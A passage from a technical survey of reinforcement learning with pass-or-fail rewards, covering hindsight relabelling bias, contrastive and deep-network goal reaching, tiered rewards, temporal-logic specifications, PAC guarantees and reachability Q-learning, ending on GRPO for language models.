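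This reward counts many near-perfect attempts as failures. Lin and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by randomly corrupting the reward for an arm learning to reach targets. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes counted as failures. Its performance dropped sharply as more failures counted as successes, because those rewards drew it to the wrong places. With exact matching, the method could push a rope into a target shape using images alone. This version preserves the objective only approximately, but the researchers prove a limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be under the true reward.

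### Why relabelling overrates lucky outcomes

Blier and Ollivier prove that relabelling is unbiased in a deterministic world where every goal is reachable from every starting state. The correct Q-values are then a stable solution, and relabelling preserves the objective. In a random world, relabelling can change which policy looks best.

Suppose a shortcut leads to the goal 25% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot stuck in a pit. The robot takes it 100 times while aiming for the goal. In replay, the learner keeps the original goal for one attempt in five and uses the final state as the goal for the rest. The 20 attempts with the original goal contain 5 successes and 15 failures. The other 80 contain 20 successes and 60 failures. Those 20 successes are still labelled with the real goal because they ended there, but the 60 failures now count as successful trips to the pit. Of the 40 attempts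 labelled with the real goal, 25 succeeded, so the shortcut appears to work 62.5% of the time.

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this survivorship bias. *ARCHER* (2018), an earlier attempt to counter it, relates it to hindsight bias in psychology, where people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it was. Blier and Ollivier give an extreme example in which one action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling records the action as a good way to get there, so the agent learns to choose it every time.

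Schramm and colleagues derive the size of the distortion. Among steps labelled with goal g, the chance of moving to s′ is the true chance multiplied by

P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

where P(g | ·) is the probability that relabelling later picks g. Kolobov and colleagues used a ratio of the same form to count only successful traces, but they had first ruled out every action that lowered the chance of success. Relabelling omits that first step.

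The correction learns these probabilities and weights each stored step to cancel the ratio. In the shortcut example, successes are overrepresented by a factor of five, so a weight of one fifth brings the estimate back to 25%. In simulation, a car trained with ordinary relabelling ran a red light, while one trained with the correction waited. A robot throwing a ball in occasional wind succeeded 75% of the time with the correction and 55% without it. A physical robot reached six goals out of ten with the correction and four without it, but ten trials are too few to show much. On three deterministic arm tasks, the correction matched ordinary relabelling. It needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

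The two values used for the binary reward also matter. Zhang and Stadie (2022) found in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* that, with relabelling, rewards of −1 and 0 worked significantly better than 0 and 1.

### Values as distances

Under the minimum-time reward, the best possible value for a state and a goal is minus the expected number of steps between them. A learner that estimates values for every pair of state and goal is therefore learning a map of distances, measured in steps. These distances obey the triangle inequality:

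d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

because travelling through w is one way to get from s to g. Unlike ordinary distances, they can differ by direction. In the reset corridor, ten correct moves lead from the start to position 10, but one wrong move leads back. Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric.

Discounted success has the same structure, except that the values multiply instead of adding. If the best values are 0.9 from s to w and 0.8 from w to g, the best value from s to g is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Taking the negative logarithm of each value turns this into a triangle inequality, which holds even when outcomes are random.

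A designer can build the triangle inequality into a network so that its distance estimates can't violate it. If the network puts B 5 steps from A and C 7 steps from B, it can't put C more than 12 steps from A, even if no trace has gone from A to C. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several such methods, including metric residual networks and quasimetric learning. The inequality holds for the best policy, but a controller that is still learning may get from A to B and from B to C, yet fail to get from A to C.

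### Learning values with a classifier

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates values without using rewards. The method trains a classifier on pairs, each combining a state and action with a second state. The second state comes from later in the same trace in a positive pair, and from the future of a randomly chosen step in a negative pair. The gap in a positive pair is k steps with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), so it averages 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

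One network turns the state and action into a vector, another does the same for the second state, and the classifier's score is the product of the two vectors. A perfectly trained classifier gives the score

ln [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g | s, a) is how often g appears as a future state after taking action a in state s, and p(g) is how often it appears overall. For example, if g is three times as common as usual after turning left and 1.5 times as common after turning right, the controller should turn left. Dividing by p(g) doesn't affect this choice, because p(g) is the same for every action.

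#### What the classifier estimates

The quantity p(g | s, a) is the discounted chance of being at the goal:

(1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = g)

where the sum runs over all future steps t. (For continuous states, it is a probability density.) Maximising it means going to the goal and staying there. For a single goal state, it equals discounted success, E[γ^T], multiplied by the discounted share of time that the controller spends at the goal from its first arrival onwards. At γ = 0.99, a controller that arrives at step 20 and stays scores 0.818. One that arrives at step 100 and stays scores 0.366, and one that passes through once at step 20 scores only 0.008.

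If the controller can stay at the goal, this objective ranks policies in the same order as discounted success. It can therefore also rank a risky policy above a safer one, as it would at the fork described earlier with γ = 0.95.

An ideal classifier doesn't have relabelling's survivorship bias, because attempts that end in the pit still lower the share of futures following the shortcut that contain the goal. But its estimate is flawed in another way, because the stored traces come from a controller that was aiming for many different goals. As a result, p(g | s, a) describes the controller's average behaviour rather than its behaviour when aiming for g. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the method converges under some assumptions, but only for a version that discards some training examples.

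### One hard goal and no easier ones

Goal-conditioned learners usually practise on goals of varying difficulty. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, instead had a contrastive learner aim for the same hard goal in every episode. The learner received one observation of the goal state and no rewards or demonstrations. They tested it on three simulated robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze, with five runs each. They also ran a random policy to measure how hard the tasks were.

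| Task | Random steps without a success | Average attempts before the learner's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 75 million | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 75 million | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 75 million | 15,895 |
| Cross a spiral maze | 40 million | 11,724 |

The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, all long before its first success. On all four tasks, aiming only for the hard goal worked better than practising on a mix of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. SAC rarely reached the goal, whether it used a sparse reward, relabelling or a dense reward. Vasan and colleagues derived their rule of thumb about chance successes for SAC with a minimum-time reward. These results limit the rule's scope, because a contrastive learner can start learning without any chance successes.

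The two-network design was essential, because the method stopped working well when one network processed the state, action and goal together. The policy also did worse when its updates used only the hard goal, so training on many goals helped even though the agent aimed for only one. When the researchers set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

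Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the method explored so well, but Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They show that the policy in effect collects a reward for visiting states whose vectors resemble the goal's. At first, nearly every state's vector does. Training on failed traces makes the visited states less similar to the goal, so the policy moves to others. After a success, the states along the successful route become more similar to the goal, and the policy repeats that route.

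The proof that similarity fades assumes the goal's own vector stays fixed. But a version that used tables instead of neural networks explored the same way, which suggests the effect comes from the training objective and the compact vectors. The discounted sum of the hidden reward is the learner's current estimate of how likely it is to reach the goal, so the hidden reward doesn't replace the original objective.

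### Does contrastive learning need very deep networks?

Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive learners with up to 1,024 layers, using shortcut connections between layers to keep training stable. They scored each controller by how many of 1,000 steps it spent near the goal. Networks of up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times as high as four-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as high in long mazes and over 50 times as high on some simulated humanoid tasks. These ratios can exaggerate the improvement when the starting score is low, since a rise from 3 steps to 150 would be fifty-fold.

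The gains often came in jumps. With four-layer networks, the humanoid fell or threw itself at the target. With 16 layers it walked there upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall. Training became unstable at 1,024 layers, so the researchers kept the policy network at 512 and used 1,024 only for the classifier.

In one maze, the agent had to move away from the goal first to get around a wall. The four-layer network's values roughly followed the straight-line distance to the goal, so they discouraged this detour, as a distance reward would. The 64-layer network's values followed the route through the maze.

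Deeper networks did better partly because they explored better. When a deep and a shallow network learned from the same traces, the deep one did much better than the shallow one if a deep network had collected the traces, but both did poorly if a shallow network had. Greater depth did not help SAC, with or without relabelling, or TD3 with relabelling, and there was little evidence that it helped contrastive learning from a fixed dataset.

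Research in 2026 found ways to get similar gains with fewer layers. *ANCRe* (2026) changed how the layers connect in the same setup, and 16 layers then matched or outperformed 64 on four tasks. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) gave the classifier sequences of three actions instead of single actions. On a hard maze, two layers then did about as well as 16 had with single actions. Li and colleagues, whose correction for falls is described in an earlier section, matched or outperformed the standard 64-layer method with eight layers on every task in their depth comparison. Depth still helped in their version, so these results support the original finding but suggest that ordinary deep networks use their layers inefficiently.

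In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) also changed the objective. They trained a classifier to predict the step on which the controller will first reach the goal. If a trace ends before the controller gets there, they count it only as evidence that arrival takes longer than the trace, not as a failure. This method estimates the discounted minimum-time return. With that objective alone, the humanoid lunged at the target and fell, so they redefined arrival as staying at the goal for several steps in a row. On long walking tasks that required stability, controllers trained this way with 32 layers spent 2 to 8 times as long at the goal as those trained by contrastive learning with up to 64 layers. The two methods did about equally well on robot-arm tasks.

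### Other ways to find the first success

A learner can also start its episodes close to the goal and move the start back as it improves. In the 20-move reset corridor, it would then have to guess only one unknown move at each stage. That takes about 40 guesses in total, compared with about two million steps for a random search. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a simpler version for picking up a box, starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that the arm could learn without this help if some goals were on the table instead of in the air. Changing the start doesn't change the reward, so the best action in each state stays the same. But a network that can't represent the best policy everywhere may perform better from the starting states used in training than from others. Resetting to a chosen state is also easy in a simulator but often difficult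 with a physical robot.

Demonstrations supply successes directly. The objective stays the same if the learner only adds them to its stored data, as the cart-pole controller did with its one recorded success, but rewarding the controller for copying the demonstrator changes the objective unless that reward fades to zero. Zhang and Stadie found a similar problem when they treated relabelled traces as demonstrations. Simply adding an imitation term to Q-learning made performance worse, and the term helped only when limited to actions that brought the agent closer to the goal according to the Q-values.

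Auxiliary tasks train the learner on something else, such as moving an object or predicting the next observation, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to the main task. The main objective stays the same if each task has its own reward and the controller can identify the current task, although the tasks may compete for capacity in a shared network. If the designer instead adds the extra rewards to the main one, the controller maximises the combined reward.

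A novelty bonus rewards the learner for visiting unfamiliar states. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a bonus of α/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. With α = 1, their best setting, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, which cancels the penalty of −1 for being outside the goal, and 0.1 on the hundredth. The bonus changes the objective early in training, but the original objective returns as it fades. In a very large space, however, most states stay unfamiliar, so the bonus may never fade much. On the three arm tasks, the learner with this bonus made only some progress at sliding the puck and none on the other two.

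## What changes when the task is written as a specification over states?

The simplest specification is a goal set, and any trace that enters the set satisfies it. The designer's choice of set affects how hard the task is to learn and what the controller learns to do.

### Choosing the goal set

Suppose a fingertip can move anywhere in a 1 m cube, and the goal set is a ball inside it. The ball's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so halving the radius divides the volume by 8. With a radius of 10 cm, one random point in 239 lies inside the ball. At 5 cm it is one in 1,910, and at 2.5 cm one in 15,279. If the fingertip must also move slowly, the goal set gains three dimensions, one for each component of velocity, and shrinks even faster as the tolerances tighten.

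A goal set's volume is only a rough guide to how hard it is to reach, because a robot's early movements don't spread evenly over the space. A pendulum hangs down by itself, so a small goal set at the bottom is easy to reach and a larger one at the top is hard. But enlarging a goal set never makes it harder to reach, since every trace that enters the smaller set also enters the larger one. A larger set also requires less precision. The cart-pole controllers described earlier had a wide goal set, so their training did little to favor holding the pole exactly upright.

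Three similar instructions describe different tasks. "Touch the target" requires one state with the fingertip inside the target. "Stop at the target" requires one state with the fingertip inside and almost at rest. "Stay in the target" requires the fingertip to be inside in every state from some step onwards. A fingertip that stops inside and then drifts out satisfies the second instruction but not the third. A designer can turn "stay" into an ordinary goal set only by working out the states from which the controller can keep the fingertip inside.

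### Adding states to avoid

In a reach-avoid task, the controller must reach the goal without first entering a bad state, such as lava or a pit. If outcomes are certain, policies are easy to rank. Success beats failure, a faster success beats a slower one, and a later failure beats an earlier one. If outcomes are random, the designer might have to decide whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle.

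Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, rank two policies only when the comparison is clear. One policy dominates another if, for every number of steps t, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal by step t and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a strict difference somewhere. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a reward based only on the type of state always leads to a Pareto-optimal policy if goals and obstacles end the episode and

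r_obstacle < r_ordinary/(1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term, w, is the discounted return from wandering among ordinary states forever. The rule prevents both sign errors described in the section on trace length because it makes hitting an obstacle worth less than wandering forever and reaching the goal worth more.

A short calculation shows why the rule works. A trace that reaches the goal after T steps returns w + γ^T(r_goal − w), and the formula for hitting an obstacle is the same with r_obstacle. Let G be the average of γ^T over all traces, counting only those that reach the goal, and let O be the same average for obstacles. The expected return is then

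w + (r_goal − w)G − (w − r_obstacle)O

Under the rule, both brackets are positive. A policy that dominates another has a higher G, a lower O, or both, so it always has a higher return. A dominated policy therefore can't be the best one under the reward.

The rule is easy to break by accident. In a small gridworld with lava, Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards that ranked lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal, and 90.5% of them led to a dominated policy. The rule also doesn't settle hard trade-offs, such as the fork described earlier, where neither route dominates the other. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of −1 per step and 0 at the goal, any reward below −20 for the pit satisfies the rule, but the robot takes the safe route only if that reward is below about −67.

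With more than three tiers, the reward can also guide the learner. Each tier's reward, divided by 1 − γ, must be greater than the reward of the tier below, and no reward may be positive. The controller then moves to higher tiers as fast as it can and avoids falling back. But the rewards grow quickly in magnitude. In one six-tier example with γ = 0.95, they are 0 at the goal, then −0.1, −2.1, −42.1, −842.1 and −16,842.1. The same construction with γ = 0.99 would need a reward of about −10 million for the lowest tier.

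Learners with tiered rewards generally learned faster than learners with a step penalty, both in gridworlds and in three tasks with image observations. On a task with four connected rooms, more than five tiers slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues scaled all rewards to between −1 and 0, which they suspect made the higher tiers almost indistinguishable.

### Temporal logic

Some tasks depend on the order of events, which a goal set and an avoid set can't express. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such tasks. The designer first labels each state with the basic statements that are true in it, such as "goal" or "pit". Formulas then combine these statements using "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and four operators:

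- X a: a is true at the next step.
- F a: a is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G a: a is true now and at every later step ("always").
- a U b: a stays true until b becomes true, and b does become true.

(¬pit) U goal means "stay out of the pit until you reach the goal", and F(A ∧ F B) means "reach A, and then reach B". In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three standard control tasks as LTL formulas. *Mountain Car* is F goal, *Cart Pole* is G up, and swinging up a pendulum and balancing it is F G up. Touching a target is F target, while reaching it and staying there is F G target.

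Each trace either satisfies a formula or doesn't, and a policy's score is the probability that its trace satisfies the formula. For F goal ("eventually goal"), this is the probability of reaching the goal.

#### Why the controller needs a memory

Suppose a robot is in the middle of a corridor with A at the left end and B at the right, and its task is F(A ∧ F B), which means visiting A and then B. It should go left if it hasn't visited A yet and right if it has. No policy based on position alone can choose correctly in both cases, because the robot's position is the same. A reward based on position can't distinguish them either, as Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for the task of going somewhere and coming back.

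An automaton supplies the missing memory. It is a small machine that reads the label of each new state and tracks progress through the task. For this task it has three states: "waiting for A", "waiting for B" and "done". The learner treats the pair of robot state and automaton state as its new state. In a corridor of 100 squares, there are 300 such pairs, and the best action depends only on the current pair. The learner doesn't need to know any transition probabilities to track the pair, because it just takes an action, observes the new square, looks up the label and updates the automaton.

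A reward machine is an automaton that also gives rewards. If a robot must visit A and then B, the machine could give a reward of 1 for moving from "waiting for B" to "done", so reaching B before A earns nothing. The reward can now depend on the past, but if the learner discounts it, the objective still favours fast success over reliable success.

An automaton can also make learning easier. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications using Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simulated car-like robot on LTL tasks. A reward only for satisfying the whole formula would have been too rare, so they also rewarded automaton moves that lead towards satisfying it. They also started each episode from a random automaton state, so that the robot could practise reaching B without first reaching A. They could set this state freely because it exists only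 in the program's memory.

#### Every task becomes a reachability task

A run satisfies F(A ∧ F B) once it reaches any pair whose automaton state is "done". A formula such as F G target is never complete at a particular moment, because the fingertip could always leave the target later. For these formulas, the reduction uses end components. An end component is a set of states, with certain actions allowed in each. Using only those actions, the controller can stay in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other.

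Once the controller is in a suitable end component, it can satisfy the rest of the formula with probability 1, so the task is to maximise the probability of reaching a state from which it can do this. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, note that finding these states requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. An algorithm that solves reachability can therefore solve every LTL task.

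The reduction also shows how strict these formulas are. Suppose vibration knocks an arm out of its target with probability 0.001 at every step, whatever the controller does. The arm will leave the target again and again, so every policy satisfies F G target with probability 0. An arm that spends 99% of its time in the target therefore gets the same score as one that never goes there.

### No discounted reward works for all dynamics

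For any one finite task, the policy most likely to reach the goal is optimal if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. But the designer has to choose γ without knowing the transition probabilities, and in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that no choice works in general. They construct a task with four states and two possible first actions where, for any discounted reward and any γ, some transition probabilities make the optimal policy differ from the one most likely to reach the goal.

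In their example, a direct action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. A patient action leads to a waiting state, from which the robot moves to the goal with probability q at each step. The proof has two parts:

1. If p = 1 and q = 0, only the direct action reaches the goal. The reward must therefore give a higher return for going straight to the goal than for waiting forever, by some margin.
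2. Now let p be slightly below 1 and q slightly above 0. The patient action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is the better one. But because of discounting, nearly all of the return comes from the first steps, and if q is tiny, the robot almost always spends them waiting. The patient action therefore still returns about as much as waiting forever, and the direct action wins.

Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival, p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, so that the patient action takes 100 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, the direct action is worth 0.89 and the patient one 0.49, which is the wrong ranking. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects it, with values of 0.90 for the direct action and 0.99 for the patient one. But if q is 0.00001, the patient action is worth only 0.09 at γ = 0.9999, and the ranking is wrong again.

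The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so using a reward machine doesn't avoid the problem. The proof doesn't apply if the task has a fixed time limit of H steps. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that in this case, a reward of 1 after H steps if the trace satisfies the specification, and 0 otherwise, represents the task exactly.

### No fixed number of samples is enough

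The second negative result is about learning itself and holds whatever reward the learner uses. Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the learner finds a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that can be calculated in advance. This number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

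Yang and colleagues show that F goal has no such guarantee, using two worlds that look the same at first. A robot has two actions. One takes it to the goal with probability p, the other takes it to a trap with probability p, and otherwise it stays where it is. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. Always choosing the right action succeeds with probability 1, and always choosing the wrong one never succeeds. Until the robot moves, it has no evidence about which world it is in. After N tries, the probability that it has moved at all is at most

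1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent try succeeds with probability p equal to one in a million, the learner has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one success in 100,000 tries. More tries would help here, but for any number of tries N fixed in advance, there is a p so small that the learner will probably see no successes and have to guess.

Yang and colleagues prove that PAC guarantees exist for exactly the formulas that a prefix of fixed length always decides, such as "a is true for the first two steps". This excludes F goal and G ¬trap, because the agent might first reach the goal or the trap just after the prefix ends. The earlier bounds on the number of episodes are consistent with this result, since they assume episodes of fixed length.

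Discounted rewards do have PAC guarantees because, for any tolerance, two traces that share a long enough prefix have returns that differ by less than that tolerance. At γ = 0.99, for example, the rewards after step 459 contribute less than 1% of the maximum possible return. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that this property is sufficient for a PAC guarantee and that discounted reward machines also have it.

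In the two worlds, discounting makes the choice easier by shrinking the difference in value between the right and wrong actions. With p at one in a million and γ = 0.99, the right action has a discounted success of only 0.0001. A learner that guesses wrong is therefore still within any reasonable tolerance of the optimal value, although its robot will never reach the goal.

### Guarantees from one extra number

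A learner can have a PAC guarantee for reachability if it also knows which transitions are possible, or a lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability. With a bound of 0.001, for example, a learner that has tried an action 4,603 times without leaving a region can be 99% sure that the action never leaves it.

Designers rarely know such facts about an unknown world. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) instead uses the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the goal when failed traces count as 0. The designer sets a limit ℓ on this average, and the learner looks for the most reliable policy within the limit.

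The learner can use the limit to decide when to stop a trace. If the expected conditional distance is at most ℓ, the probability of succeeding after more than H steps is at most ℓ/H, since otherwise those late successes alone would push the average above ℓ. The learner therefore loses little by stopping each trace after H steps, which turns the problem into one with a fixed time limit. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the same idea for two-player games. With a known expected distance L, a horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε steps changes the success probability by at most ε/2. For L = 50 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,020 steps.

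Svoboda and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to ℓ. If the only important decision comes after ℓ steps on average, the learner has to guess until it gets there. The required ℓ can be large even in a small world. In a chain like the reset corridor, where each step succeeds with probability 0.1 and a failure sends the robot back to the start, three successes in a row take more than 1,000 steps on average.

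The designer can choose the limit ℓ without knowing the world, but the guarantee then covers only policies within that limit. With a limit of 5 at the fork, the learner couldn't choose the safe route alone. The limit therefore works much like a deadline, though the designer at least states it in steps.

### Finding the best policy eventually

Without an extra number, a learner can still have an asymptotic guarantee, meaning its policies approach the best one if it keeps learning forever. One way to get this guarantee is to replace the discounted sum of rewards with the long-run average reward per step.

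When the task is only to reach a goal, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the controller first reaches it. Alur and colleagues show that the expected long-run average reward then equals the probability of reaching the goal, because the average is 1 for a trace that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. They leave open whether this approach extends to all LTL tasks.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* that such a specification can be translated into a long-run average reward if the reward has a memory. Any policy that is optimal for the reward is then optimal for the specification. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit doesn't affect a long-run average, so without a memory, a car that visits once and then stays at home forever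 gets the same score as one that never leaves home.

The reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each step inside a suitable end component, but staying inside doesn't guarantee that the specification is met. For example, a robot that must keep returning to a charger might have an end component of two rooms, only one of which has the charger. The robot could stay in the other room forever without leaving the component. The machine therefore assigns one action to each state so that the robot keeps passing through the whole component, and it stops giving rewards if the robot deviates from those actions. Because the learner doesn't know the possible transitions, the machine also has to record every transition seen so far, which makes it exponentially large.

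Le and colleagues maximise the average reward by solving a sequence of discounted problems, with discount factor 1 − 1/k and tolerance 1/k in round k. With probability 1, every policy found from some round onwards is optimal. This is consistent with Alur and colleagues' theorem because the discount factor keeps rising.

#### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues work with reachability directly. Their algorithm runs in stages. In stage k, it guesses that the smallest transition probability is 1/2^k and collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that guess, with a tolerance and a failure probability that are also 1/2^k. The proof has three steps:

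1. The guess eventually falls below the true smallest probability, and the guarantee then holds. If the true value is 0.01, this happens at stage 7.
2. The algorithm considers only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. There is therefore a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap, any policy within it is optimal.
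3. The failure probabilities of the stages add up to a finite number. By a standard result in probability theory, only finitely many stages fail.

On nine benchmarks, many of them models of communication and coordination protocols, the policy's success rate settled at stage 2 in the median case. The algorithm also calculates upper and lower bounds on the best success probability, but on one benchmark these began to converge only around stage 16. The algorithm therefore found a good policy long before it could prove the policy was good.

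### Q-learning without a discount

The staged algorithm stores an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) introduces *Quasar*, which stores only a table of Q-values and a count of visits. Quasar fixes the value of goal states at 1 and of all other terminal states at 0, and otherwise uses the Q-learning update with no reward and no discount, so the Q-values estimate the probability of reaching the goal.

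Ordinary Q-learning converges because each exact update shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. This argument fails when γ = 1. Chang and Bansal instead assume that the world has no traps, meaning no end components among its non-terminal states, so no policy can postpone the end of an episode forever. If T(s) is the expected number of steps from state s until the episode ends under the policy that delays it the longest, then T(s) is finite.

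They measure the error in each state relative to T(s). Suppose the error in every state is at most c times T. Taking a step uses up one unit of the expected time, so the average of T over the next states is at most T(s) − 1. After an exact update, the error in s is therefore at most

c(T(s) − 1) = c · T(s) · (1 − 1/T(s))

Every relative error shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest T(s). If T_max is 100, the factor is 0.99, as with a discount factor of 0.99. But the environment determines this factor, and the learner doesn't need its value. Random outcomes add noise, which averages out if the learner keeps trying every action and the step sizes shrink suitably. Chang and Bansal prove that, with probability 1, the policy that always takes the highest-valued action eventually becomes exactly optimal.

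The no-trap condition excludes many ordinary tasks. In a simple corridor, a robot can walk back and forth forever, so the corridor is a trap. A standard fix merges each trap into a single state and keeps only the actions that can leave it. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, which a learner in an unknown world has to discover first. Three of the nine benchmarks contained traps, which Chang and Bansal merged before training. They describe learning in arbitrary worlds as the most pressing next step.

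#### Replaying each episode backwards

Chang and Bansal tested two versions on the nine benchmarks. One updates its value estimates after every step. The other waits until the episode ends and updates them in reverse order, so one success can affect the estimates all the way back to the start. The table shows, for five of the benchmarks, how many samples each method needed before its estimate of the best success probability from the start stayed within 0.01 of the true value. Each run had a 36-hour limit.

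| Benchmark | Fewest steps to the goal | Best success probability | Backward updates | Updates at every step | Staged algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 147 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 million | 930 million |
| firewire | 76 | 1 | 215 | Not reached | Not reached |
| pacman | 7 | 0.551 | 10,000 | 15 million | Not reached |
| csma | 47 | 0.5 | 10 million | Not reached | Not reached |

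The order of the updates made a large difference on *firewire*. The version that updated at every step still estimated a success probability of 0 after 280 million samples, even though every episode had reached the goal.

The smallest numbers in the table need careful interpretation because the learner can reach a correct estimate without comparing the available actions. With backward updates, the first update of an entry replaces it completely, so a single success can raise the estimate at the start to 1, which is the true value on six of the nine benchmarks. On *pacman* and *csma*, the learner has to average over successes and failures, and it needed far more samples.

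The comparison also favours Quasar because it measures value estimates. The staged algorithm's estimate was the midpoint between its two bounds, which Palasamudram and colleagues had found to settle much later than its policies. The experiment therefore shows that Quasar needs far fewer samples to estimate success probabilities, but not how much faster Quasar finds a good policy.

### Graded satisfaction

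A formula gives the same score to a near miss and a complete failure, so it is as hard to learn from as any other all-or-nothing signal. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities, has a graded score called robustness, which is positive when a trace satisfies the formula, negative when it violates it, and larger in magnitude the wider the margin.

Suppose a fingertip must eventually come within 5 cm of a target and always stay at least 10 cm from an obstacle. The first part scores 5 minus the smallest distance to the target, and the second scores the smallest distance to the obstacle minus 10. Since both parts must hold, the total is the lower of the two scores. A trace that gets within 2 cm of the target and 11 cm of the obstacle scores 3 and 1, so its total is 1. A trace that misses the target area by 1 cm scores −1, and one that misses it by 50 cm scores −50, so the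 score now ranks the nearer miss higher.

A policy that maximises average robustness may not maximise the probability of success. A policy that always scores 1 never fails. One that scores 3 on 80% of its traces and −1 on the rest has a higher average, 2.2, but fails one time in five. The score also depends on units, since a designer who combines a distance with an angle has to decide how many centimetres to treat as equivalent to one degree. Because the total is the lowest of several scores, improving any other part doesn't change it.

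Robustness can also be used to monitor a controller without being its objective. *pacSTL* (2025) predicts a set of possible movements for other agents and calculates the range of robustness scores they could produce. The specification holds for every predicted movement if the whole range is positive, and the outcome is uncertain if the range includes zero. The method also bounds the probability that the true score falls outside the range.

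Discounted versions of LTL grade satisfaction by time instead of distance, giving earlier events more weight. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that such formulas translate directly into discounted rewards, which makes PAC guarantees possible again. However, discounting tends, as usual, to favour fast but unreliable policies.

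## How are pass-or-fail rewards used to train language models and robot policies?

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare a language model's final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes this task as an MDP. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action adds the next step of the solution. The model is the policy, and its expected return is the probability that its answer passes the check. This is a reachability probability with a limit on the length of the trace.

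Robot training can also use a pass-or-fail reward. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is 1 if the robot completes the instruction and 0 otherwise.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method common in this work, has no critic. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and attempt i receives the advantage

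Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

where Rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a group of eight, leaving out δ, the advantages are:

| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
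|---|---|---|
| 0 | None in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None in the group |

If all eight attempts have the same outcome, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 92% of groups (0.99⁸) contain no success. At a 10% chance, 43% contain none. The problem returns when the policy becomes very good, since at a 99% success rate 92% of groups contain no failure.

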